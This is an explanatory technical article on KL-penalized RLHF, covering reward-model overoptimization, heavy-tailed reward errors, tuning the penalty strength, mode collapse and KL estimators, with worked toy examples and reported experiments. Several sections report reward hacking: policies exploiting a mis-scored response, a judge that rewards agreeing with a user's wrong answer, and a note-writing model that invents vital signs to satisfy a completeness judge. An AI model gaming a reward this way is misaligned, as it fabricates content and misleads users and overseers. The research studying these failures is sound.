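Suppose the reference model also suggests seawater, one time in a thousand, and the other three probabilities shrink slightly so that the total is still 1. The true reward for seawater is −2, but the reward model gives it 3. All the other scores are correct.

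| β | Probability of seawater | Expected learned reward | Expected true reward | KL from reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (limit) | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.055 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | 0.248 | 1.51 | 0.27 | 1.79 |
| 0.2 | 0.967 | 2.94 | −1.89 | 6.59 |

As the penalty weakens, the learned reward always rises. The true reward rises at first, because the scores for ordinary drinks are right, and falls once seawater gets much of the probability. Researchers call this second phase overoptimization or reward hacking. They often cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

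### Overoptimization in experiments

Nobody can make such a table for a real language model, because the true reward is unknown and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this problem by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with this "gold" model and used them to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

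They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold reward followed

- d · (a − b · ln d) for reinforcement learning
- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n

where a and b are fitted constants. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting level at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

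Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but both policies' gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random noise in the scores can't explain the fall. If the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and noise are both normally distributed, then expected true reward rises by Var(true)/[Var(true) + Var(noise)] for each extra point of learned reward. That fraction may be small but is never negative. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length when the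 answers are already too long.

Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. A policy trained with the penalty reached a higher learned reward at a given divergence than one trained without it, as expected, because the targets offer the best trade-off between learned reward and divergence. But the gold reward at that divergence was no higher. The penalty made training settle sooner, much as early stopping would have, and widened the gap between learned and gold reward. They set it to zero in their other experiments. They warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings, and their algorithm also limits how far each update can move the policy, which slows the drift from the initial model.

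Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods such as DPO, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted them about as well as the formula did. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off but didn't remove the overoptimization.

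### When the errors have heavy tails

Whether a KL penalty can contain reward errors depends on how common extreme errors are. The theorem about heavy-tailed error by Kwa and colleagues rests on a simple construction. Take the responses whose learned reward exceeds some large number t, and raise their total probability to c/t. Because each of them scores at least t, they add about c or more to the expected reward. The KL divergence this costs is at most about

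(c/t) · ln(1/P), where P is the reference model's probability of a score above t

Suppose P falls like 1/t³ and c is 10. With t = 1,000, the policy gives extreme responses 1% of its probability, and its KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it gives them 0.001%, and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. In both cases the expected learned reward rises by 10. If P fell like exp(−t), giving extreme responses the same probabilities would produce a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold. With a heavy tail, such a policy can therefore be as close to the reference model as we like, and if the true reward is light-tailed, the policy's expected true reward hardly changes.

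Such a policy is no worse than the reference model, so the penalty gives some protection. If the true reward is normally distributed under the reference model with standard deviation σ, a policy at a divergence of K nats can't gain or lose more than σ√(2K) in expected true reward, however wrong the reward model is. This bound limits the damage when the divergence is small, but it doesn't ensure an improvement.

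Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the expected true reward under π* grows without limit as β falls to zero. The independence condition is hard to weaken. They describe a case in which errors average to zero at every level of quality, but only responses of middling quality have any error. The highest scores then all come from middling responses, so selecting for them gives no improvement.

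To check whether real reward models have light or heavy tails, they sampled 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter chat model and scored them with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. Scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Assigning 1% of the policy's probability to the best one would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the reward by only about 0.02. These tests measured the learned reward, not its error, and the search may have missed sequences with more extreme scores.

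The tests make the fall in gold reward harder to explain, since light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should have prevented it. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the errors probably depend on quality, and that the KL penalty can't be the whole reason RLHF works as well as it does. A bounded reward would rule out the heavy-tailed failure, but it can introduce other errors. A bounded reward for a stock-trading program, for example, might not distinguish enough between a large loss and a ruinous one.

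### Choosing how far to tilt

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 accept that the reward is flawed and look for the best point on the path from the reference model to pure reward maximization. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, do this without retraining the model. They show that best-of-n comes very close to sampling from π* if n is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. In a numerical check that assumed uniformly distributed scores, the two methods' divergences from the reference model differed by at most 0.007 nats at the same expected reward. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses responses scored with both the learned and the true reward to find the setting at which the true reward peaks.

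HedgeTune relies on the expected true reward having a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded true reward, its expected value either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once along paths such as the one that starts at the reference model and lowers β. This does not hold for every bounded true reward. Suppose the learned scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true reward is 1 for scores from 0.5 to 0.9 and above 0.995, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward is 0.41 under the reference model, 0.55 at β = 0.2, 0.20 at β = 0.025 and 0.99 at β = 0.001, so it changes direction twice. There is a single peak if the true reward rises with the learned score up to some level and falls beyond it.

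Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how the best divergence depends on the amount of comparison data. In their theoretical model, every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a fraction p of all responses relevant. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, no policy can gain more than

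σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Some procedure provably comes within a constant factor of this limit, even when the labelers' choices are noisy. Developers should therefore let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the data. Doubling the number of comparisons justifies adding at most ln 2 (about 0.69) nats. If p is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.6σ, and 600,000 allow up to 3.8σ.

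The assumption that rewards are independent is strong. It means that judging one response gives no information about similar ones, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalizes. Still, the formula worked in practice. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label up to 300,000 comparisons between responses to 1,000 prompts, then trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels. The square-root-of-logarithm law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold reward, and did better than linear or square-root growth in every setting they tested.

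### Changing the tilt or repairing the reward

A single penalty strength scales the good and bad parts of the reward together. Wang and colleagues use the same form of target as Slocum and colleagues, with separate weights for the reference model and the reward:

π_ref(y)^a · exp(b · r(y))

With a = 1 and b = 1/β this is π*. Wang and colleagues choose the weights by gradient ascent on a small set of responses with known true rewards. The weight b can be negative, which makes sense if the reward model is so systematically wrong that favoring responses with lower learned rewards works better.

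The same formula can combine several models, each with its own weight, but their analysis of a question with two possible answers shows that correlated errors limit the benefit. Suppose each model's log-odds for the correct answer are normally distributed across questions with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. One model is right 84% of the time. Ten equally weighted models with independent errors are right 99.9% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, ten models are right 96% of the time, and adding more cannot raise accuracy above 97.7%. Wang and colleagues report that calibrated weights made the method more robust to bad rewards in tests on visual questions and school mathematics. Those tasks have checkable answers, so the labels needed for calibration are easy to obtain.

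No choice of weights teaches a reward model that seawater is undrinkable if the calibration set doesn't contain any. Dandapanthula and colleagues work on that part of the problem, asking which responses experts should label before training begins. Replacing the variances in their integral with a single upper bound gives

loss ≤ (1/2β) · (coverage factor) · (variance of the remaining error on the labeled distribution)

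A response's coverage factor is its highest probability under any of the intermediate targets divided by its probability of being drawn for labeling. If developers label samples from the reference model, the factor for seawater at β = 0.4 is about 248. An expert would have to read a thousand samples on average to see the seawater response once, although it would make up a quarter of the trained model's output.

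Their remedy is to sample responses from an "envelope" distribution. For each response, they take the highest probability that any plausible correction of the reward could give it, then scale these values to add up to 1. They prove that this distribution minimizes the worst-case coverage factor. Constructing it requires an assumption about how far the true reward can be from the current one, and they acknowledge that developers usually can't check this.

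In one experiment, Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after the user had expressed belief in a wrong answer. The researchers allowed only two answers, the correct one and the user's, so that they could calculate the target exactly. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time. The target for a judge that rewarded agreement with the user, at β = 0.25, was wrong 37.7% of the time. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's own answers left the error above 33%, because almost all of those answers were correct. Using 256 labels on answers from the envelope instead reduced the error to 2.1%.

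In a second experiment, which used actual training, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. An automated judge scored the notes for completeness, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs. Another language model revised the judge's instructions after seeing eight labeled notes, and the note-writer was then trained with DPO.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score (0 to 1) |
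|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge revised on ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge revised on envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The envelope prevented the damage, but the notes were hardly better than before training. The quality scores are averages over three training runs and came from GPT-5.6 Terra, not physicians.

### A prior to trust, or a guard against the reward

The two readings of the KL penalty differ on what a better reward model should change. In the Bayesian reading, the reference model remains the prior however accurate the scores are, so better data is no reason to lower β. The right measure is then J with the true reward, which Dandapanthula and colleagues use.

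Kwa and colleagues instead say that the main purpose of the penalty is to limit the consequences of errors in the reward. On that view, a policy should be judged by its expected true reward, and developers use the penalty because they don't know that reward. When the reward model misjudges seawater, the best β is about 0.6. Once it scores seawater correctly, the best β is zero and the language model should always suggest water. The logarithmic law of Aouad and colleagues quantifies this view, since the permitted divergence grows as the data improve.

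Hubinger and colleagues want the penalty for both reasons. It makes the trained model a conditioned version of the original, and it limits how far the policy optimizes a reward that they would trust only up to a point. Based on experiments by Gao and colleagues, they suspect that early stopping differs little from an explicit penalty. But they add that this evidence doesn't settle how the model generalizes, because the penalized policy gets a higher learned reward at the same divergence and so is a different policy.

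The two views can be combined exactly when the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are both normal with equal variances. A response's learned score should then count for only half its value as evidence about the true reward. Putting this halved score into the formula for π* is the same as doubling β, so the penalty strength can reflect both trust in the prior and doubt about the reward. The seawater error is different because a high score is itself a reason for suspicion, and no value of β makes the target treat the highest scores as less convincing than moderate ones.

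## Loss of diversity as a property of the target itself

Even with an accurate reward, a model trained by RLHF may give nearly the same answer every time. Researchers call this diversity collapse or mode collapse, where a mode is a cluster of high-probability responses. Korbak and colleagues argue that the KL penalty prevents it, because a policy that maximizes reward alone ends up on a few top-scoring responses, while the optimum for the penalized policy is the full distribution π*. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) contains a similar short proof. The target π* multiplies each reference probability by a positive number, so if the reference model gives every response some probability, the target does too.

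But that probability can be tiny. In the drinks example at β = 0.1, only about one in 175,000 responses from the target suggests coffee. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the target itself has often collapsed under common settings, so unlimited data and perfect optimization wouldn't help. They count a target as diverse only if all high-reward responses have high probability.

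### The odds between two responses

Their argument rests on the formula for the target's odds between two responses:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β)

Suppose first that the reference model gives both responses the same probability, so their probabilities under the target differ only through the exponential factor. With β = 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of 0.01 makes the better response exp(10), or about 22,000, times as probable as the other, and a gap of 0.1 makes it about 10⁴³ times as probable. Yet on the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.01 means that labelers split 50.25 to 49.75, and it would take more than 100,000 comparisons of the same two responses to detect such a split reliably.

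How much diversity is lost depends on β. The same reward gap changes the relative probability of two outputs by a factor of 2.7 at β = 0.01 but only 1.1 at β = 0.1. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus doesn't help, because the target still depends exponentially on the reward. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) makes the same point about image generators.

Now suppose the rewards are equal, as they are for any two correct answers in RLVR. The exponential factor is 1, so if the reference model produces one correct answer 100 times as often as another, the target does too, at every β. Say the reference model gives the common answer 50% of the time, the rare one 0.5% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. At β = 0.1, the target gives the common answer 99% of the time and the rare one 1%. Lowering β further removes the remaining wrong answers but leaves the rare correct one at about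 1%.

In this second case, the target is exactly as varied among correct answers as the reference model. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty, varying its strength β. On the PantryPlan task, the untrained model's correct answers were already varied, with a diversity score of 0.91. After training with β = 0.3, the score was 0.93, and the model solved 83% of problems within eight attempts. On the MathIR task, the model trained with the same β solved only 21% of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82% for a method that rehearses stored solutions. A strong penalty can therefore preserve existing variety, but it may also prevent the model from learning the task.

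When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, one value of β makes the two responses equally probable:

β = [r(y₂) − r(y₁)] / [ln π_ref(y₁) − ln π_ref(y₂)]

GX-Chen and colleagues tested this formula on a toy policy that chooses one of 100 tokens. Two tokens had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and their log-probabilities under the reference model were −4.05 and −5.95. The formula predicts that the second token becomes more probable than the first when β falls below about 0.132, and the trained policies did switch between 0.15 and 0.10. In the drinks example, coffee and tea are equally probable at β = 1, and tea and water at β = 0.63. No value of β makes all three equal, so tuning the penalty is a poor way to get an even spread.

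### A forward KL penalty

Some developers replace the penalty with the forward KL from the reference model, KL(π_ref, π), hoping that it will stop the policy from dropping responses. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the new optimum with a Lagrange multiplier:

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / [Λ − r(y)]

Here Λ is larger than the highest reward and is chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two responses with equal rewards have the same denominator, so odds of 100 to 1 under the reference model again stay the same. When rewards differ, a small β makes every numerator small, and the probabilities can add up to 1 only if Λ is very close to the highest reward. The response with the highest reward then has a denominator near zero and gets most of the probability. In the drinks example at β = 0.1, water gets 91%, compared with 99.7% under the standard penalty.

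The forward penalty does sharpen more gently. With two equally likely responses, a reward gap of 0.01 and β = 0.001, the odds are about 20 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a general bound for strategies, meaning groups of responses that solve a problem in the same way. If the best strategy's reward exceeds every other's by at least Δ, its share of the optimum is at least

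1 − β · (1 − its share under the reference model)/Δ

For the two responses above, this gives at least 95%.

The penalty's name is also misleading about what training does. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for general rewards, maximizing this objective isn't equivalent to minimizing the forward KL to any fixed distribution. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that it has the same optimum as the standard objective with the reward r replaced by −β ln(Λ − r), up to a constant. This function increases with r, so changing the penalty amounts to rescaling the rewards unevenly while keeping their order.

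### Evening out the good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward so that the standard penalty leads to an even target. They call the method Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It adds a few steps to each round of training:

1. Set a threshold above which a response counts as good. For a checker this is a correct answer, and for a reward model it can be a high percentile of the scores in the current batch.
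2. Among the good responses in the batch, find the one that the reference model considers most probable. This is the anchor, z.
3. Leave the rewards of all responses below the threshold unchanged.
4. Give every good response y the reward r(z) + β · [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)].
5. Update the policy with the usual algorithm.

Substituting the new reward into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y) and gives every good response the same weight, π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β). For two correct answers with reference odds of 100 to 1, the adjustment adds only 0.0046 to the rare one's reward at β = 0.001. In the drinks example with β = 0.1, if tea and water count as good and tea is the anchor, water's reward falls from 1.39 to 0.80 and the target gives each drink a probability of one half. The labelers' preference for water over tea disappears because MARA uses the original scores of good responses only to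 classify them as good.

The first experiment asked a 3-billion-parameter language model for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded any valid answer in the right format. With ordinary KL penalties of various strengths, all but one of the runs ended up giving a single number, usually 1, which the reference model favored. Many of the runs with MARA produced the two numbers about equally often. By the ratio result, the target keeps the reference model's odds when rewards are equal. This explains the preference for 1 but not necessarily the full collapse. Any run that produced only 2s had moved away from its target, so training must have added some of the collapse.

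In the second experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter chat model with a reward model, then asked it for ten answers to each test prompt. A different reward model scored the answers. RLOO, like GRPO, is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Model | Test reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
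| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, standard penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA had the highest test reward and the most varied wording. The number of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the last row stands out, and it differs from GRPO by less than two standard errors of the difference. Ordinary training had barely reduced the number of distinct answers in the first place. All the trained models had less variety of meaning than the untrained one, and MARA didn't restore it.

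The third experiment used chemical language models, which write molecules as strings of text. The reward combined a simulated fit to a target protein, similarity to known drugs, a limit on hydrogen-bond donors and whether software could find a way to make the molecule. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a leading algorithm for this task, let each method evaluate 10,000 molecules, and counted the distinct molecules that scored above 0.80 and 0.85. On one version of the task, MARA found 6,834 molecules above 0.80, against 6,569 for REINVENT, and 1,796 above 0.85, against 1,614. On a version that allowed only one type of chemical reaction, the counts were 5,635 against 5,433 and 1,235 against 1,098. These gains of 4% to 12% are modest, and only two of the four are statistically significant. MARA's molecules weren't more varied in structure, and on one measure REINVENT did significantly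 better at the 0.80 threshold of the first version (67 against 59).

Like the choice distribution, MARA's even target favors solutions that can be worded in many ways. A checker that tests only the final answer would accept a correct answer after pages of nonsense, and the adjusted reward cancels the effect of the low probability the reference model gives such texts. In practice, the policy may never encounter them, because it learns only from responses it generates.

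### Probability in proportion to reward

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the loss of diversity to reward maximization itself and propose a target that doesn't involve the reference model. They group responses into outcomes, such as final answers, and study how ordinary gradient ascent on expected reward changes the odds between two of them. With pᵢ for the current probability of outcome i and aᵢ for its reward minus the current average,

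rate of change of ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

If two outcomes have the same above-average reward, the more common one therefore gains probability faster. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, even when rewards are equal. That conclusion is too broad, because if all possible outcomes have the same reward, every aᵢ is zero and the probabilities don't change. The equation also doesn't cover the KL-regularized objective.

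Their remedy is to divide each reward by the current probability of its outcome. During training, the logit of outcome i (its log-probability before normalization) then changes at the rate rᵢ − pᵢ · (sum of all rewards). This is zero when

pᵢ = rᵢ / (sum of all rewards)

Sinha and colleagues prove that, for nonnegative rewards, training converges to this distribution. Their proof relies on a quantity that decreases during training and equals, up to a constant, the forward KL from the reward-proportional distribution to the policy, so their method also fits a distribution.

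Under this target, rewards of 1.00 and 0.99 give odds of 1.01 to 1, and equal rewards give equal probabilities whatever the reference model prefers. The drawback is that the probabilities depend on where the reward's zero is set. In the drinks example, the rewards of 0, ln 2 and ln 4 give coffee 0%, tea 33% and water 67%. Adding 1 to every reward changes this to 20%, 33% and 47%, although the labelers' preferences are the same. Multiplying every reward by a constant has no effect. The KL-regularized target does the opposite, changing when rewards are multiplied by a constant but not when a constant is added. Proportional targets are therefore better suited to rewards with a meaningful zero, such as a checker's verdict, than to Bradley-Terry scores.

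Sinha and colleagues tested the method on puzzles with a known, finite set of valid answers, using a 4-billion-parameter model and a KL penalty. GRPO recovered 16% of the valid causal graphs, 32% of the valid block structures and 10% of the valid Boolean expressions. With the rescaled rewards, it recovered 44%, 90% and 61%. Grouping by outcome avoids the wording problem, but developers must be able to tell when two responses give the same answer. The algorithm must also estimate each outcome's probability from a small group of samples, and these estimates become unreliable when there are many possible outcomes.

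### Which spread is wanted

GX-Chen and colleagues consider the reference model's odds of 100 to 1 between two correct answers a flaw, whereas Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, think they are worth preserving. They call the filtered model the ideal target because it always answers correctly and, in their view, preserves all the diversity of the reference model. When trained models are less diverse, they attribute the loss to reverse KL, the divergence that training minimizes to approach the target.

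Conditioning supports their choice, since it leaves the odds between answers with equal reward unchanged. The reference model's odds may also contain information that the checker misses, such as which of two proofs is readable and which is garbled.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that equal probability for all correct solutions is optimal under two separate criteria. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) points out that the RLHF optimum is the policy closest to the reference model among those that reach a given average reward, and that this definition does not require it to cover all acceptable answers. The case for even coverage is strongest when someone is searching for a solution. If a model uses two methods with odds of 100 to 1 and only the rare one extends to a harder problem, 64 attempts have a 47% chance of including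 the rare method. With even odds, they would almost certainly include it. For a user who needs only one correct answer, both distributions work equally well.

The table shows the odds that each target gives in two cases, with β = 0.001 where there is a penalty.

| Target | Equal rewards, reference odds of 100 to 1 | Rewards of 1.00 and 0.99, equal reference probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Standard KL penalty | 100 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 |
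| Forward KL penalty (only two possible responses) | 100 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Filtered model, if both pass | 100 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| MARA, if both count as good | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Reward-proportional | 1 to 1 | 1.01 to 1 |

The first column is about whether the reference model's preferences among equally good answers should count, and the second is about how much a small difference in quality should matter. Kruszewski and colleagues disagree with GX-Chen and colleagues on the first question, but both groups would reject the 22,000 to 1 ratio in the second column if both answers were good enough.

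The mathematics can't settle either question, because any distribution p over responses that the reference model can produce is the optimum for some reward. Setting r(y) = β · ln [p(y)/π_ref(y)] gives

π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) = p(y)

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) calls such a reward a "log-density correction", since it is positive where the reference model gives too little probability and negative where it gives too much. MARA's adjustment is a correction of this kind, with a target that spreads probability evenly over good responses. The filtered model is the limit of such targets as p for wrong answers goes to zero. Developers therefore have no reason to want a distribution just because it maximizes J for some reward.

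*MaD-RL* (2026) lets the designer choose the target distribution. It trains models to solve mathematics and programming problems in several languages, rewarding them both for correct answers and for matching a chosen distribution over the languages. The starting models used the languages about equally, but training on correctness alone concentrated them on Chinese for one set of mathematics problems, Spanish for another and Python for programming. When the target was an even spread, every version of the method came closer to it than the best run trained only on correctness, but accuracy on held-out problems was 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points lower.

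## Whether training reaches the target distribution

Developers can choose almost any target by choosing the reward, but the trained model may end up far from it. The policy with the highest J among those the network can express is also the closest to π* in reverse KL, but it may still be far from π* if the network cannot express π*. Training may also end before reaching that policy, or the program may estimate the KL penalty in a way that changes the objective.

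### When the network cannot express the target

To sample from the filtered model, a language model has to adjust its probabilities wherever a text could continue in more than one way, so that each correct answer keeps its share of the probability. Dymetman cites proofs that for some simple checkers no standard token-by-token model can do this. Producing the same correct answer every time is much easier, because the model only has to give high probability to one token at each position.

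When the target is out of reach, a small β makes the pass rate dominate the comparison between the remaining policies. For a yes-or-no reward,

J(π′) − J(π) = (difference in pass rate) − β · (difference in KL from the reference model)

Dymetman demonstrates the effect with his five responses, of which the first three pass. He compares two policies, here called A and B.

| Distribution | Probabilities of the five responses | Pass rate | Total variation distance from the filtered model | KL from reference model (nats) |
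|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Policy A | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Policy B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.22 |

Policy A is nearly the filtered model with a few failures mixed in. Policy B gives one answer 88% of the time. B's pass rate is 0.05 higher and its KL from the reference model is 0.78 nats larger, so B has the higher J when β is below 0.05/0.78 ≈ 0.064. At β = 0.05, the target fails only about twice in a billion samples, so it is almost identical to the filtered model. B is still closer to the target in reverse KL, because the penalty for each failure grows with the logarithm of how rare failures are under the target.

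Dymetman then trained a policy small enough for exact calculation. The responses are the 27 sequences of three tokens drawn from 0, 1 and 2. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine sequences. The reference model takes all earlier tokens into account and passes about 35% of the time. The policy is a bigram model, which sees only the previous token, so it chooses the third token without knowing the first. Gradient ascent on the exact value of J gave these policies:

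| β | Entropy (nats) | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 at 37%, the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 at 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 at 99.6% |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0. Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random reference models, whose pass rates ranged from 25% to 42%. At β = 0.02, the trained policies passed 99.6% of the time on average, but their total variation distance from the filtered model averaged 0.70. The closest bigram policies he found averaged 0.36. The forward KL from the filtered model averaged 5.86 nats for the trained policies and 0.95 for the bigram policies that minimize it. However, those forward-KL policies passed only 43% of the time, so they wouldn't suit a developer who needs correct answers.

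The limits of the network explain only part of this collapse. If a bigram policy always passes, each middle token can appear between only one pair of matching tokens, so the policy can produce at most three of the nine passing sequences. A policy that divided its probability between 000, 111 and 222 in proportion to the reference model would pass as often as one that always produces 000 and would be closer to the reference model, so its J would be higher. In the run in the table, the three sequences make up about 51% of the filtered model and 000 about 33%, so at β = 0.01 the difference in J is only about 0.004. Gradient ascent did not find this small improvement, and the policy ended up with one sequence instead of three.

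### Runs that end before the target

Dymetman saw a similar failure even when the policy could see both earlier tokens and so could represent the filtered model exactly. With a small β, gradient ascent from the reference model collapsed, because the early gains in pass rate drove the policy towards a single sequence. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. So the values of β used earlier in a run can change the final policy, even though π* depends only on the last value.

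Developers also stop runs before they settle. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran at most 1,000 gradient steps in their instruction-following experiments and stopped early according to the win rate on training prompts. It is tempting to think of an early-stopped policy as the target for a larger β, but in general it isn't. Suppose the policy stores one adjustable number, its logit, for each drink. Gradient ascent then changes each logit at a rate equal to the drink's probability times the amount by which its corrected score exceeds the average. At the start, the rates are

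- 0.3 · (0.693 − 0.347) = 0.104 for tea
- 0.1 · (1.386 − 0.347) = 0.104 for water

Tea and water therefore gain at the same rate at first, so tea stays three times as probable as water. The targets shift the odds towards water immediately, to 1.5 to 1 at β = 1. Water has the higher reward, but the policy rarely suggests it, so training rarely reinforces it.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) found that the learned reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. This seems at first to support the idea that real training runs follow the target distributions. Korbak and colleagues acknowledged that their Bayesian account didn't explain the square-root relationship.

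The formula for π* does predict a square root. The expected reward under the target rises with 1/β at a rate equal to the variance of the reward. If this variance stays near σ², its value under the reference model, the reward gain is about σ²/β and the KL divergence is about σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

gain in expected reward ≈ σ · √(2 · KL)

This is exact at every β when rewards are normally distributed under the reference model, and it has the same form as the limit that Aouad and colleagues later derived for optimizing with limited data. In the drinks example, where σ is 0.465, it predicts gains of 0.24 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1, compared with true gains of 0.26 and 1.04.

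But a policy can follow a square-root law without being near any target. Any small, smooth change to the reference model alters the expected reward in proportion to its size and the KL divergence in proportion to its square. The direction of the change affects only the slope, which is σ√2 times the correlation between a response's reward and the relative change in its probability. This correlation is 1 for the targets and 0.91 for the first gradient steps in the drinks example, even though those steps leave the odds between tea and water unchanged. A square-root curve is therefore weak evidence that a run is following the targets.

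### Estimating the penalty from samples

The KL divergence between two models is a sum over all possible responses, so programs estimate it from the responses that the policy has just written. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two common estimators. If ρ is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, the estimates for that token are

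- K1 = −ln ρ
- K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

K1 and K3 both have the correct average, because ρ averages 1 over tokens drawn from the policy. Suppose the reference model gives coffee and tea equal probability and the policy gives coffee 60% and tea 40%. K1 is 0.182 for coffee and −0.223 for tea, while K3 is 0.016 for coffee and 0.027 for tea. Both average 0.020 under the policy, but K3 varies much less, which is why many programs use it.

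Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, and an estimator that is correct on average can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy's weights changes both the estimate for each sampled response and which responses the policy samples. Some programs subtract the estimate from the reward and treat it as a fixed number, which captures only the effect on sampling. Others add it to the loss and differentiate it, which captures only the effect on the estimate. With K1, the effect on the estimate averages zero, so putting K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, while putting it in the loss adds noise but no penalty on average.

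K3 gives a biased gradient whether it is used in the loss or in the reward. In the loss, it gives the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref, π), between next-token distributions on text sampled from the policy. In the reward, it gives the correct gradient minus this forward KL gradient.

The table shows the average gradient with respect to coffee's logit when the reference model suggests coffee half the time and the policy suggests it nine times in ten. A positive number means the penalty moves the policy back towards the reference model. The last column gives Shah and colleagues' results from training 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on competition mathematics.

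| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.198 (correct) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the loss | 0.400 | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.202 | Partial or complete collapse |

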